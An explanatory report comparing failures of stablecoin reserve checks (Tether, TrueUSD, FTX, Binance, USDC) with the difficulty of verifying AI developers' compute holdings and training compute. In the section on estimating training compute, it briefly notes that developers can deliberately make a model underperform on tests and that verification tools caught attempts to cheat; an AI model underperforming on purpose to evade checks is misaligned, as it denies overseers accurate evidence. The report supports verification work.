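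On 1 November 2018, Tether announced that it had a new bank and that dollars "safely deposited in our bank accounts" fully backed its tokens. According to the New York investigators, this was no longer true by the next day. The CFTC found that Tether transferred $625 million of its reserve to Bitfinex that month. In exchange, Bitfinex told Crypto Capital to credit Tether with $625 million in its ledger. The CFTC concluded that, by then, the two firms' money at Crypto Capital was at best encumbered and more likely completely inaccessible.

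Tether had swapped cash it could pay out the same day for a claim on money that Bitfinex had spent months failing to recover. The reserve's total on paper stayed the same, so an accountant who examined only the total would have missed the swap. To detect it, the accountant would have needed to ask who held each part and whether they would pay it on request.

Reliable information about Tether's reserves would have been hard to get. Tether and Bitfinex had at least 51 arrangements with third parties that held or had supplied their funds, but had formal contracts for only 22. Until at least 2018, Tether tracked its reserve mainly in a spreadsheet that staff updated by hand. A confirmation from Crypto Capital would have been weak evidence, because the company was giving its clients evasive answers.

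### Tether's reply

Tether paid $41 million to settle with the CFTC, and Tether and Bitfinex paid $18.5 million to settle with New York. They admitted no wrongdoing in either case. In its *Statement on Tether's Settlement with the CFTC*, Tether said the order found only that the reserve had not always been entirely in cash and in an account under Tether's name, not that its tokens had ever lacked full backing. It also said it had always held adequate reserves and had never failed to meet a redemption request.

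The first point is a fair reading of the order. The 27.6% figure measures dollars in certain accounts, and the CFTC did not calculate whether Tether's total assets exceeded its debts. Bitfinex's parent company also repaid its loan from Tether in full by January 2021. But Tether had promised customers that it held dollars in its own bank accounts, and it had not told them that they were also relying on the financial health of an exchange that its managers ran.

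Tether's record of meeting redemptions is weaker evidence of full backing than the company suggests. An issuer whose reserves fall short can meet every request until the requests exceed its available cash. For about a year from November 2017, Tether also stopped redeeming tokens directly. Customers had to go through Bitfinex, so few could test whether Tether itself would redeem their tokens.

Until February 2019, Tether's website promised that "traditional currency held in our reserves" matched every token. Tether then updated its terms of service so that the reserve could include other assets and loans to affiliated companies, and said that this had resolved the matter. The change made the claim more accurate but added nothing to the reserve. Similarly, if management defines the reserve broadly enough, an accountant can truthfully attest that a loan to an affiliated company is part of it.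 Tether had not completed an audit when it settled with the CFTC, and KPMG's audit came only in 2026.

### An investment described as cash

The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued TrueCoin and its sister company TrustToken, alleging that reports on the dollar token TrueUSD misled the public about what was in its reserve (SEC, 2024). TrueUSD's accountants provided these reports in "real-time", which seemed to solve the problem of the chosen date. TrueCoin, a Californian company, launched the token in 2018. It sold the business to Techteryx, a company in the British Virgin Islands, in December 2020, but stayed heavily involved in running it until July 2023.

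One report, for 2 December 2020, listed about $332.5 million under "US Dollars held in Trust Account(s)" against 302.1 million tokens, which would have looked like a comfortable 10% surplus. According to a footnote, the figure included cash equivalents, which are safe short-term investments that the holder can quickly turn into a known amount of cash.

According to the SEC, some of the money was in a fund that did not fit this description. The fund financed commodity trading, and its offering document described its shares as speculative and suitable only for people who could afford to lose most or all of their investment. It aimed to allow withdrawals only once a quarter. According to later court papers in Dubai, this was the Aria Commodity Finance Fund, based in the Cayman Islands, and it received $97 million of the reserve between July and December 2020. If the full $97 million had been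 transferred by the date of the report, the remaining assets would have covered only about 78% of the tokens.

The SEC alleges that the reports also valued the fund at cost, so an investment bought for $100 million would still be listed at $100 million, whatever had happened to it since. By October 2022 the fund had failed to meet redemption requests on time. A March 2023 report still described the holdings in much the same reassuring terms, although the fund made up about 24% of the reserve. Frequent updates could refresh the bank balances but not the value of the fund, because nobody was measuring it.

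According to the SEC, $565 million of the reserve was in the fund by about March 2022, equal to 37% of the tokens in circulation. By September 2024, the fund accounted for more than 99% of the reserve. The last part of that increase probably needed no new investment. If the fund holding stayed near $500 million, the total reserve was around $2.1 billion when the fund's share was 24% and little more than $500 million when it was 99%. The SEC says there were several large redemptions after July 2023, which would have used up the available cash and left the remaining holders with a claim on a fund that was not paying.

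In March 2021, TrustToken said that blockchain applications could automatically verify that dollars in reserve backed every TrueUSD token. The SEC alleges that the claim was false because part of the reserve was already in the fund.

The two companies settled without admitting or denying these claims (SEC, 2024), so no court has tested them at trial. Each company agreed to pay a penalty of $163,766, and TrueCoin agreed to give up about another $372,000 in profits and interest. Neither Techteryx nor the accounting firms were defendants.

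### Money that went to a different company

Even a report that described the fund honestly would have been wrong about where most of the money went. Techteryx has been trying to recover the money through a court in Dubai's international financial centre, and *Amended Judgment of H.E. Justice Michael Black KC* (Black, 2025) sets out the payments. First Digital Trust, the Hong Kong company looking after the reserve, is said to have invested $468 million in the Aria fund between May 2021 and March 2022. But $456 million of this went directly to Aria Commodities DMCC, a Dubai trading company. Matthew Brittain was chief executive of the fund and managing director of the trading company, and his wife was the trading company's only shareholder.

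The parties disagree about why. Techteryx alleges fraud. Brittain says First Digital asked for the money to go to the trading company. First Digital's chief executive, Vincent Chok, denies this. Brittain has sometimes described the payments as loans and sometimes as an investment. The trading company has not been able to show exactly what it did with the money, and blames the passage of time.

According to the trading company, First Digital noticed around the end of 2022 that it had never received shares in the fund. Brittain says they then corrected this by backdating new subscription documents to the original payments and transferring assets from the trading company to the fund. The fund's auditors appear to have accepted this. Techteryx calls the whole exercise a fiction that Brittain first put forward during the court case.

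If that account is correct, the company responsible for the reserve did not notice for more than a year that it lacked the shares it was supposed to own. Asking the fund for its register of shareholders should have revealed the gap, although an accountant would have had to treat the reply with caution because the fund was controlled by the man whose other company had received the money. The judge explains in *Reasons for the Order of H.E. Justice Michael Black KC* (Black, 2025) that the lack of evidence that the fund had issued the shares weighed most heavily in his original decision to freeze assets.

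The two sides agree that the fund has returned only $65.15 million of the money invested, which leaves about $500 million unpaid. In February 2025 the court froze up to $456 million of the trading company's assets, and in July it kept the freeze in place. Techteryx's case had to be "more than barely capable of serious argument" but not likely to win, so the freeze was not a finding of fraud. The fraud claims are before the courts in Hong Kong.

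On 16 March 2026, Techteryx asked the Dubai court to hold Brittain and two companies in contempt for failing to comply with its orders, according to *Amended Order with Reasons of H.E. Justice Michael Black* (Black, 2026). The judge has postponed the hearing three times. In *Order with Reasons of H.E. Justice Michael Black* (Black, 2026), issued on 1 September, he set the hearing for 26 October and declined to make any finding on contempt before then.

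The crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun says he lent Techteryx around $460 million to refill the reserve and prevent TrueUSD's collapse, according to The Standard's *Crypto boss lent US460m to Techteryx accuses First Digital Trust of insolvency*. Such a loan would protect token holders as long as the lender did not want the money back. But an accountant who counted the cash without the debt would report that the reserve was full, and the bank would confirm the cash balance.

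### Debts that nobody counted

A custodian can have every asset it claims and still be unable to pay if it owes more than it says. FTX, once one of the largest crypto exchanges, failed in November 2022 with a shortfall of about $8 billion in customers' money. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research, which had been using FTX customers' deposits. FTX's software let Alameda run up a negative balance of billions of dollars without the forced sale of assets that any other customer would have faced. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

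Alameda's account at FTX had a negative balance, like the invented customer with minus 6 in the Merkle tree example. If FTX had published a tree that included Alameda's account, the total debt could have come out billions of dollars too low.

Two accounting firms, Prager Metis and Armanino, audited and approved the 2021 accounts of different parts of the FTX group. John Ray, who took over the group in bankruptcy, said that to his knowledge nobody had audited Alameda. An auditor who sees only one of two closely connected companies can easily miss what one owes the other. The SEC later accused Prager Metis of failing to appreciate the risk in FTX's relationship with Alameda, and the firm settled without admitting or denying the charge.

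After FTX collapsed, other exchanges rushed to reassure their customers. Binance, the largest, hired the accounting firm Mazars, which published a report in December 2022. The report covered only bitcoin and used agreed-upon procedures, so Mazars gave no opinion. Binance's bitcoin came to about 97% of what it owed customers in bitcoin. Deducting the bitcoin that customers had borrowed against other assets raised the figure to about 101%. Both figures could be correct, so whether Binance appeared to have a surplus or a shortfall depended on which one was used. That choice depended in turn on the value of the other assets, which the report did not cover.

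About a week later, Mazars suspended such work for all its crypto clients and removed the reports from its website, citing concern about how the public understood them. It did not say that Binance or any other client was short of assets, so customers lost a source of evidence without learning anything new about the reserves. The reports were voluntary, and Mazars could stop producing them whenever the risk to its reputation outweighed the fee.

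On 8 March 2023, PCAOB staff issued an investor warning about proof-of-reserves reports. They said the procedures behind these reports probably did not cover a company's debts or whether it had borrowed assets to make its reserve look sufficient, and that a report cannot show whether the company lent the assets out the day after the check. The PCAOB does not inspect this work, even when an accounting firm registered with it does the work.

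Tether's history supports most of these warnings. Friedman's check did not show where the $382 million had been the night before, and Tether's 2018 review could not have covered the transfers to Bitfinex, which came later. The staff's warnings are less convincing if readers took them to mean that an audit would solve the problem, since FTX's auditors had approved its accounts. An audit's wider scope helps only if it includes the companies that received the money.

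### A reserve stuck in a failed bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday, two days after the staff's warning. Circle, the issuer of USDC, held $3.3 billion of its reserve of about $40 billion there. Over the weekend, USDC fell to about 87 cents on crypto exchanges. On Sunday the US government guaranteed all the bank's deposits, and the token soon returned to a dollar.

Nobody had misstated this reserve. If an accountant had asked the bank on Thursday to confirm Circle's balance, the bank would have given the right figure. On Saturday Circle still had a valid claim for the same amount, but it could not use the money, and nearly all of it exceeded the deposit insurance limit.

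The price fell to 87 cents, which was lower than a total loss of the $3.3 billion deposit would have justified, because Circle would still have had nearly 92 cents for each token. Holders who sold at that price were presumably also worried about delay and about what other holders would do, because Circle could not process normal dollar redemptions while the banks were closed.

A reserve report that named each bank and gave the amount on deposit could have helped holders judge this risk beforehand, because they would have seen that one bank held about 8% of the reserve. The report would not have shown that the bank was about to fail, and an accountant who examines an issuer is in no position to predict that.

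### Six ways a shortfall can escape a reserve check

USDC's problem was outside the accountant's task. The other cases involve weaknesses in what the accountant checked or what management asked them to check. Some of these weaknesses would easily carry over to inspections of computer hardware. For example, a developer could fill a hall with rented servers for an inspection.

| Type of failure | Example | What could have exposed it |
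|---|---|---|
| **Chosen date:** the issuer knows when the check will happen and prepares for it | Tether, September 2017 | Bank balances for several past days that the accountant selects at random |
| **Borrowed asset:** the asset is present, but the issuer must give it back | A one-day loan would have looked just like Bitfinex's 2017 transfer to Tether | Statements from before and after the date, and questions to the bank and likely lenders about loans |
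| **Misdescribed asset:** the issuer puts a risky or slow-to-sell investment in a safer category | TrueUSD's commodity fund, as the SEC alleges | A list of every holding with its redemption terms |
| **Stale valuation:** the report repeats an old price after the asset has lost value or become hard to sell | TrueUSD's fund at cost, as the SEC alleges | A recent independent valuation, or an attempt to redeem part of the holding |
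| **Diverted custody:** someone other than the named custodian has the asset | Tether's 2018 transfers to Bitfinex; the $456 million that went to Aria's trading company | Confirmation from each company that received money, checked against contracts and share registers |
| **Omitted debts:** the assets are real, but the list of what the custodian owes is too short | FTX | An audit that covers affiliated companies as well as the custodian |

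## What changes when the holding is a capacity that cannot be stored?

An inspector who counts a gold bar on Monday can count it again on Friday. The same is true of an AI chip, which can sit in a warehouse for months, but the chip's computing time can't be stored. If the chip is idle on Monday, nobody can add those hours to Friday's.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to plan around the fact that compute capacity cannot be stored in 2026. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how Anthropic lacked the chips to serve everyone when demand peaked, while people in Europe and America were both at work. The company changed its subscriptions so that work done between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time used up more of a customer's allowance, hoping to move some of it to quieter hours. Unlike a token issuer, which can pay out Sunday's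 spare cash on Monday, Anthropic could not save spare capacity from quiet hours for the peak.

### Chips and chip-hours

Economists distinguish a stock, which is a quantity at one moment, from a flow, which is a quantity over a period. Token reserves and chips are both stocks, but the computation that chips do is a flow, measured in FLOP or chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). An accountant's attestation for a single date can confirm a stock on that date, but not compute use, because chips do that work over a period.

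Owning chips does not guarantee capacity either, since they also need power, cooling and a network. SpaceX, which merged with the AI developer xAI in February 2026, reports its "nameplate compute", which is the number of installed GPUs times the power each one needs (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs*). This figure was 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September 2026, and would exclude any chips that SpaceX owned but had not installed.

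Installed chips can also fall short of their rating. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, attribute this to slow links between chips, overheating, faults and competing users. They work for KunlunMeta Research, which promotes its own unit for measuring compute and so has an interest in finding manufacturers' datasheets inadequate. Still, the gaps they report are large. Their calibrated rating differed from the one they derived from the datasheet by 74% for AMD's MI300X chip and by 31% for Huawei's Ascend 910B.

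### One chip count, many totals

The formula for compute use (chips × peak rate × utilisation × time) turns a stock of chips into a flow. The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines for companies that must estimate a model's training compute under the AI Act. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, about that of an H100 working with sixteen-bit numbers. It runs them for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, at 40% utilisation:

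100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

At 30% utilisation the total is about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The difference between the two cases is about 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly eight times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, but an inspector would count the same 100,000 chips in both.

The true range is wider. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts utilisation in language model training at between 20% and 60%.

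| Utilisation | Compute use of 100,000 chips over 90 days |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 60% | 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 100% (theoretical ceiling) | 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP |

The Commission accepts much of this uncertainty. It asks for an estimate that is, in the company's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reported 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP when the true figure was 2.3 × 10^26 would be inside that margin. If it reported 2.3 × 10^26 and the true figure was 3.1 × 10^26, it would be just outside, because the true figure is about 35% higher than the reported one.

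The number of chips can change during the period too. The Commission tells companies to apply the formula separately to each stretch of time with a constant number of chips, then add the results. Suppose the developer had 50,000 chips for the first 80 days and 100,000 for the last ten. At 40% utilisation, it would have used about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Someone who counted the chips on the last day and assumed they had been there throughout would arrive at 3.1 × 10^26, an overstatement of 80%.

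Something like this may explain why Anthropic's reported spending on compute in 2025 looks low for its capacity. A leaked memo by its competitor OpenAI put Anthropic's data centre capacity at the end of the year at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own 1.9. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing that year, only 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year. The year-end figure would then include all of that capacity, while the annual bill would cover only the months after it was added. Cheaper chips or different accounting could also explain the gap.

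A chip count sets a ceiling on compute use. A developer with 10,000 of these chips could do at most 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, even at 100% utilisation. An inspector could therefore conclude, without knowing what the chips did, that the developer had not finished a training run of 10^26 FLOP in that time. However, the inspector would have to be sure that the developer had no other chips at any point in the 90 days. The ceiling also rises with time, and over a full year at 60% utilisation the same chips could do 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

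### No debt to redeem

An accountant can compare a token's reserve with the debt it is meant to pay, and holders also test the reserve whenever they redeem. Asking for the money can expose a problem that the paperwork hides, as Bitfinex found with Crypto Capital.

A developer that declares 100,000 chips does not owe them to anyone, so if it has only 60,000, nobody can expose the shortfall by trying to redeem a claim. Anthropic's subscribers did feel a shortage in 2026, but they had no fixed quantity of compute to redeem, so the company could respond by tightening their usage limits.

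Traders in compute do not provide the missing test. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes futures contracts on the rental prices of two Nvidia chips, with each contract covering 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU running for a month. The exchange settles these contracts in money, so someone who holds one until it expires never asks for a chip-hour. The contracts could therefore trade normally even if half the chips a developer declared did not exist.

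Cloud providers owe their customers the capacity they sell, and a company that pays for 10,000 GPUs will probably notice if only 8,000 respond. But it cannot see the provider's other contracts. A provider could sell the same chips to one customer for the day and another for the night, and both would get what they paid for. Adding up the two contracts would then count each chip twice.

A compute figure also has no natural pass mark, because there is no debt it must cover. A lender might require a minimum number of chips, and a regulator might set a maximum.

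### Title, control and access

Developers often do not own the chips they use. According to Epoch AI, cloud companies own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

The cloud company may not own the chips either. Second Order by TKN reports that SpaceX signed a lease on 1 December 2026 with a company managed by an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo. The lessor will buy up to $51.3 billion of GPUs and related equipment and rent each batch to SpaceX for about five years. SpaceX can then buy the equipment for a nominal sum. *Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back* (Deutscher, 2026) covers a report of a similar arrangement, in which Amazon would keep using chips it no longer owned.

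SpaceX also rents GPU capacity to Anthropic and Google. If it rented out some of the leased chips, the lessor would hold title to them, SpaceX would control them, and its customer would have a contract to use them. All three could truthfully count the chips as theirs in some sense. More companies can be involved. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft rents some compute from smaller cloud companies and supplies it to its own customers.

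Take a lessor that owns 100,000 chips and leases them all to one cloud provider, which rents 60,000 to developer A and 40,000 to developer B:

| Basis of the count | Lessor | Cloud provider | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title: who owns the chips | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Control: who runs the machines and can switch them off | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Contracted access: who has a right to computing time | 0 | 0 | 60,000 | 40,000 |

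Each row adds up to the correct total. But if every company chose the basis that gave it the highest figure, their declarations would add up to 300,000 chips.

Some cases do not fit neatly into any row. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to models that Anthropic or OpenAI developed, and run those models on chips in their own data centres. The developer earns revenue from these chips but may be unable to switch them to research. Epoch AI counts them towards Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for the compute and books all the revenue. It excludes the equivalent chips from OpenAI's total because OpenAI did not pay for the compute and, before 2026, booked only a fifth of the revenue. Whether these chips are counted could change either company's total by 10 to 25%.

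The right basis depends on why someone wants the figure. A lender taking chips as security needs to know who owns them. A regulator looking for large training runs should care most about access, because a developer can train a model on chips that it neither owns nor operates. An inspector who visits a data centre mainly learns who controls the machines, and would need the leases and customer contracts to establish who owns them and who has access to them.

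A useful compute declaration would therefore state its basis, the dates it covers and the other companies with a claim on the same chips. A checker could then ask the cloud provider to confirm the developer's figure, much as an auditor asks a bank to confirm a balance.

### Compute already spent

Chip-hours cannot be stored, but the result of using them can. During training, a developer's chips repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. The finished parameters are an ordinary computer file that the developer can copy and still use after the training chips are gone.

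Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s. Erben and colleagues estimate that training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have required about 67 days on those chips at 40% utilisation. At two bytes per parameter, the resulting file takes up 810 gigabytes and fits on one hard drive, so Meta could have sold every chip after training and kept the model.

An inspection the following week would have found no chips and so no compute capacity, even though the model's training compute would have been more than three times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Token holders have reason to worry when an issuer spends its reserve, because the money is gone, but a developer that has used its compute for training now has the model that the regulator wanted to know about.

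Compute can also accumulate in a model over years and across companies. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that builds on existing parameters should count the compute used to train them. It should also count the compute it used to generate private training data, even data it discarded. For example, if it generated 100 samples and trained on the best ten, it should count the compute for all 100.

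On the other hand, the developer does not have to count failed experiments. If it trained a small model to imitate a larger one (distillation), it can also leave out the compute that went into the larger model. A model's official total may therefore be well below the compute the developer's chips performed to produce it, or well above what those chips could have performed.

The model file does not reveal this total. A common estimate for language models is:

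training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens here are the short pieces of text that the model learns from, not the asset-backed tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to pass the text through the model and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Anyone with the model file can count the parameters, but the file does not list the training text. In the Commission's example, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model less than a sixth of that size took more, about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

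Erben and colleagues suggest estimating training compute from a model's test results, since performance tends to improve predictably with compute. That could help with spot checks, but a distilled model may owe its good results to compute that its developer was allowed to leave out of the declaration. Developers can also deliberately make a model do badly on tests.

Records from the training run are better evidence. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes saving snapshots of the parameters, then asking the developer for the data and settings that would produce them. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents checks on what data and compute went into a model that require less computation, and reports that they exposed a wide variety of attempts to cheat.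 *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes security processors that would attach a running total of FLOP to each intermediate result, from the random starting point to the finished model. But that hardware would have to be in place before training began, so it could not help with models that already exist.

### Electricity and cloud contracts are also metered

One objection is that other industries also sell things that are hard to store. Nobody can work out from a power station's capacity in megawatts how many megawatt-hours it generated last month, and grids store only a small share of their electricity. Utilities still charge for metered electricity, and auditors still examine their accounts. Cloud companies also charge for chip time that customers cannot use again.

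The objection is right that a flow can be verified if someone measures it as it happens. An accountant can then compare meter readings with bills for the whole period. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes this for cloud computing. Twice a year, providers would use the compute-use formula to calculate each customer's total, then check the hours against the bills. Nobody yet uses such audits to enforce export rules, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that governments could introduce them within about a year.

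*The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) reports a test of software that compares a company's own record of its AI use with its cloud bill. The researchers created a bill with known discrepancies, including unrecorded use of up to 8%, a 3% overcharge on one item, and usage that appeared in the next period's bill. The software estimated the unrecorded use to within 0.24 percentage points of the bill and found the overcharge exactly. Its designers had anticipated these kinds of error, so the test provides little evidence of how the software would perform if a company falsified both records.

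Even rough records of power and spending can be informative. Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending was 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the two methods agreed less well, at 384,000 and 506,000.

The comparison with electricity is weaker on units because an hour on a GPU can involve very different amounts of work, whereas a kilowatt-hour is a fixed amount of energy. *Agora* (2025) reports that jobs on the same hardware at the same hourly price differed by up to 45 times in their use of individual resources. A cloud bill is good evidence of how long a customer had the chips, but to convert those hours into FLOP, someone must measure or assume utilisation. Avellar and Grunewald allow for a default assumption where measurements are missing.

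Bills can still expose impossible claims. Li and colleagues propose that nobody should be able to bill for more computing time than the hardware could have delivered. They rate a group of ten servers at 59.5 of their units, which sets a limit of 42,840 unit-hours over 30 days. The operator billed 33,000 unit-hours. A provider that sold the same chip-hours twice could exceed the limit, but one with enough idle chips could sell some hours twice and stay below it.

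Meter readings are also more credible when buyer and seller have opposing interests. A customer will object to a bill that is too high, and a provider loses money if the bill is too low. A developer that uses its own chips, or those of its parent company, has no such counterparty. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX get computing power from within their own corporate groups, so an internal bill would be weak evidence of how much they used. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a cloud company's data is less useful to regulators when the company also develops the model. Developers that rent can split their work among several providers, and Avellar and Grunewald propose that the providers share information so that someone can add up the total.

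Banks keep records of past balances, so an accountant can choose a date to check after it has passed. A verifier can do the same for compute only if someone was already recording what the chips did, because counting the chips later doesn't show how they were used.

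## How quickly does a figure for compute holdings go out of date?

Suppose a developer truthfully declares that it holds 100,000 H100s. Two years later, nearly all the chips will probably still work. Their value in the owner's accounts will have fallen by a third or more, but their rental price may have risen. They will also make up a much smaller share of the world's computing capacity. How long the declaration stays useful depends on which of these matters to the reader.

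### Chips rarely wear out

The best evidence on physical failure comes from counts of replaced hardware. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from Delta, an American academic supercomputer. Its operators ran 448 A100s, the chip that preceded the H100, for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. They replaced four A100s and two H100s, which is 0.36% a year for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements in five months, so the true rate could be a few times higher.

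McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, repeats a much higher figure, about 9% a year, as the normal failure rate. It comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted 220 times in 54 days. As Zeoli points out, Meta was counting interruptions, and most memory errors go away after a restart. Out of 100,000 declared chips, about 820 would fail each year at Delta's rate and 9,000 at the higher one.

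Cloud companies usually retire chips for reasons other than failure. Google and Microsoft withdrew three older Nvidia models from their clouds after seven to nine years, and Zeoli says chip failure was not the reason for any of the withdrawals. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Over a year or two, purchases, sales and moves will therefore change a developer's chip count far more than breakdowns will.

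### One chip, two book values

A company that buys a chip for $30,000 does not usually record the whole cost as an expense at once. It spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, known as the chip's useful life. This is depreciation, and the book value is the part of the cost that the company has not yet charged. With equal yearly charges and no value left at the end, the results are:

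| Age of chip | Book value, six-year life | Book value, five-year life | Book value, three-year life | Peak rate (sixteen-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| 1 year | $25,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| 2 years | $20,000 | $18,000 | $10,000 | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| 3 years | $15,000 | $12,000 | $0 | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| 5 years | $5,000 | $0 | $0 | 10^15 FLOP/s |

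After two years, a company with 100,000 of these chips would report $2 billion of hardware on the six-year schedule and $1 billion on the three-year one, but its capacity would be 10^20 FLOP/s in both cases. Like TrueUSD's valuation of its fund at cost, a book value can differ greatly from what a buyer would pay.

Each company makes its own estimate of how long its servers will remain useful, and these estimates have changed often. In the early 2020s, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all raised theirs from three or four years to six, according to the technology research firm theCUBE Research. On 1 January 2025, two of the largest buyers of AI chips changed their estimates in opposite directions. Amazon cut the useful life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five, which added $1.4 billion to its depreciation that year (Hudson Labs, *Amazon Server and Networking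 Equipment Useful Life Changes*). Meta, which had already gone from four years to five, extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* puts the resulting reduction in depreciation at $2.92 billion.

*Amazon's AI Reality Check* (Clapham, 2025) reports that Amazon attributed its cut to faster technological development. American data centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), by the rating agency Moody's, describes a shift to shorter terms that match the life of the computing equipment.

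Critics think even five years is too long. An analysis covered by Fortune (2026) treats hardware as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and cost of capital, and puts the real life of AI hardware at about three years. The investor Michael Burry, who bets on falling share prices, has accused large technology companies of choosing long lives to inflate their profits. By contrast, theCUBE Research expects owners to move ageing GPUs to less demanding work, and predicts a modest reduction from six years to five. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that models anyone can download help keep older chips useful, because they can run cheaply on them. Ornn runs a market in computing time and sells price data, so it benefits if investors see value in older chips.

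The two sides are partly answering different questions. The purchase price is already spent, so an owner will keep running a chip as long as its income exceeds the cost of electricity, space and staff. A chip could therefore be a poor investment after three years and still be in use after eight. An investor needs to know whether the chip earned back its cost, while a regulator needs to know whether it still runs. The regulator should therefore not treat a book value of zero as a sign that the chip is no longer in use.

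### Rents that rose as the chips aged

Market prices depend on demand as well as age, and in 2026 they often rose while the chips' book value fell. Renting an H100, a chip released in 2022, cost $3.28 an hour on Ornn's platform on 7 September, up 22% in a month. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributes the rise to a shortage of newer chips, which led companies to rent H100s instead. The H100 still cost only about half as much per hour as the newer B200.

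By late November, H100 rents were nearly 60% higher than a year earlier, according to *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報. Nvidia's share price had almost halved since October. Some analysts thought tighter credit might explain the rise in rents, presumably because companies that can't borrow to buy chips have to rent them. If so, higher rents would be a poor guide to what the chips will earn over the rest of their lives. The market may already have turned, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus.

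Even on a single day, sources may disagree on the price of compute. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of actual transactions in mid-October with advertised rates, which had a median of $3.53. Valuing a fleet at the advertised median would have given a figure 29% higher than using the transaction index. Prices for different chips can also move in opposite directions. In the last week of November, the B200's rent rose 4.7% while the B300's fell 5.7% (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

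Resale values vary with how quickly the owner has to sell. The pseudonymous finance writer lesbarclays, in *Collateralized Chip Obligations (CCOs)*, collected figures for the H100 in early 2026:

| Basis of value | Price per H100 |
|---|---|
| New | $35,000–$40,000 |
| Second-hand, at fair market value | $25,000–$30,000 |
| Second-hand, sold within 30 to 90 days | $20,000–$25,000 |

These are rounded ranges for a worked example, but they show how a borrower and a lender could honestly value the same chip very differently. Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) describes the same disagreement between Nvidia and some banks and investors, who value its chips and the infrastructure around them at less than Nvidia does.

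### A fixed holding in a growing market

A chip's peak rate stays the same, so a developer that buys no more chips has a shrinking share of the world's AI computing capacity as the total grows. That total, measured in eight-bit operations, grew about 2.6-fold in a year, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A developer that held 10% of it and bought nothing would have had less than 4% a year later, and would have about 1.5% after another year of the same growth.

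The compute used to train leading language models has grown even faster, increasing fivefold each year since 2020 (Epoch AI, 2026). At that pace, a cluster that could complete a leading training run in 30 days would need 750 days to complete a leading run two years later. The cluster's FLOP/s figure would still be correct, but it would no longer be evidence that its owner could compete with the leading developers.

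### More work from the same chips

Better methods have the opposite effect, because they let old chips do more useful work. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard AI tests, which covered mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 a question in less than 18 months.

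Several improvements could cause such a fall without any change to the hardware. Distilled models are smaller, so each answer takes fewer operations. Developers can also train a model to reach an answer in fewer steps, and better software can raise utilisation.

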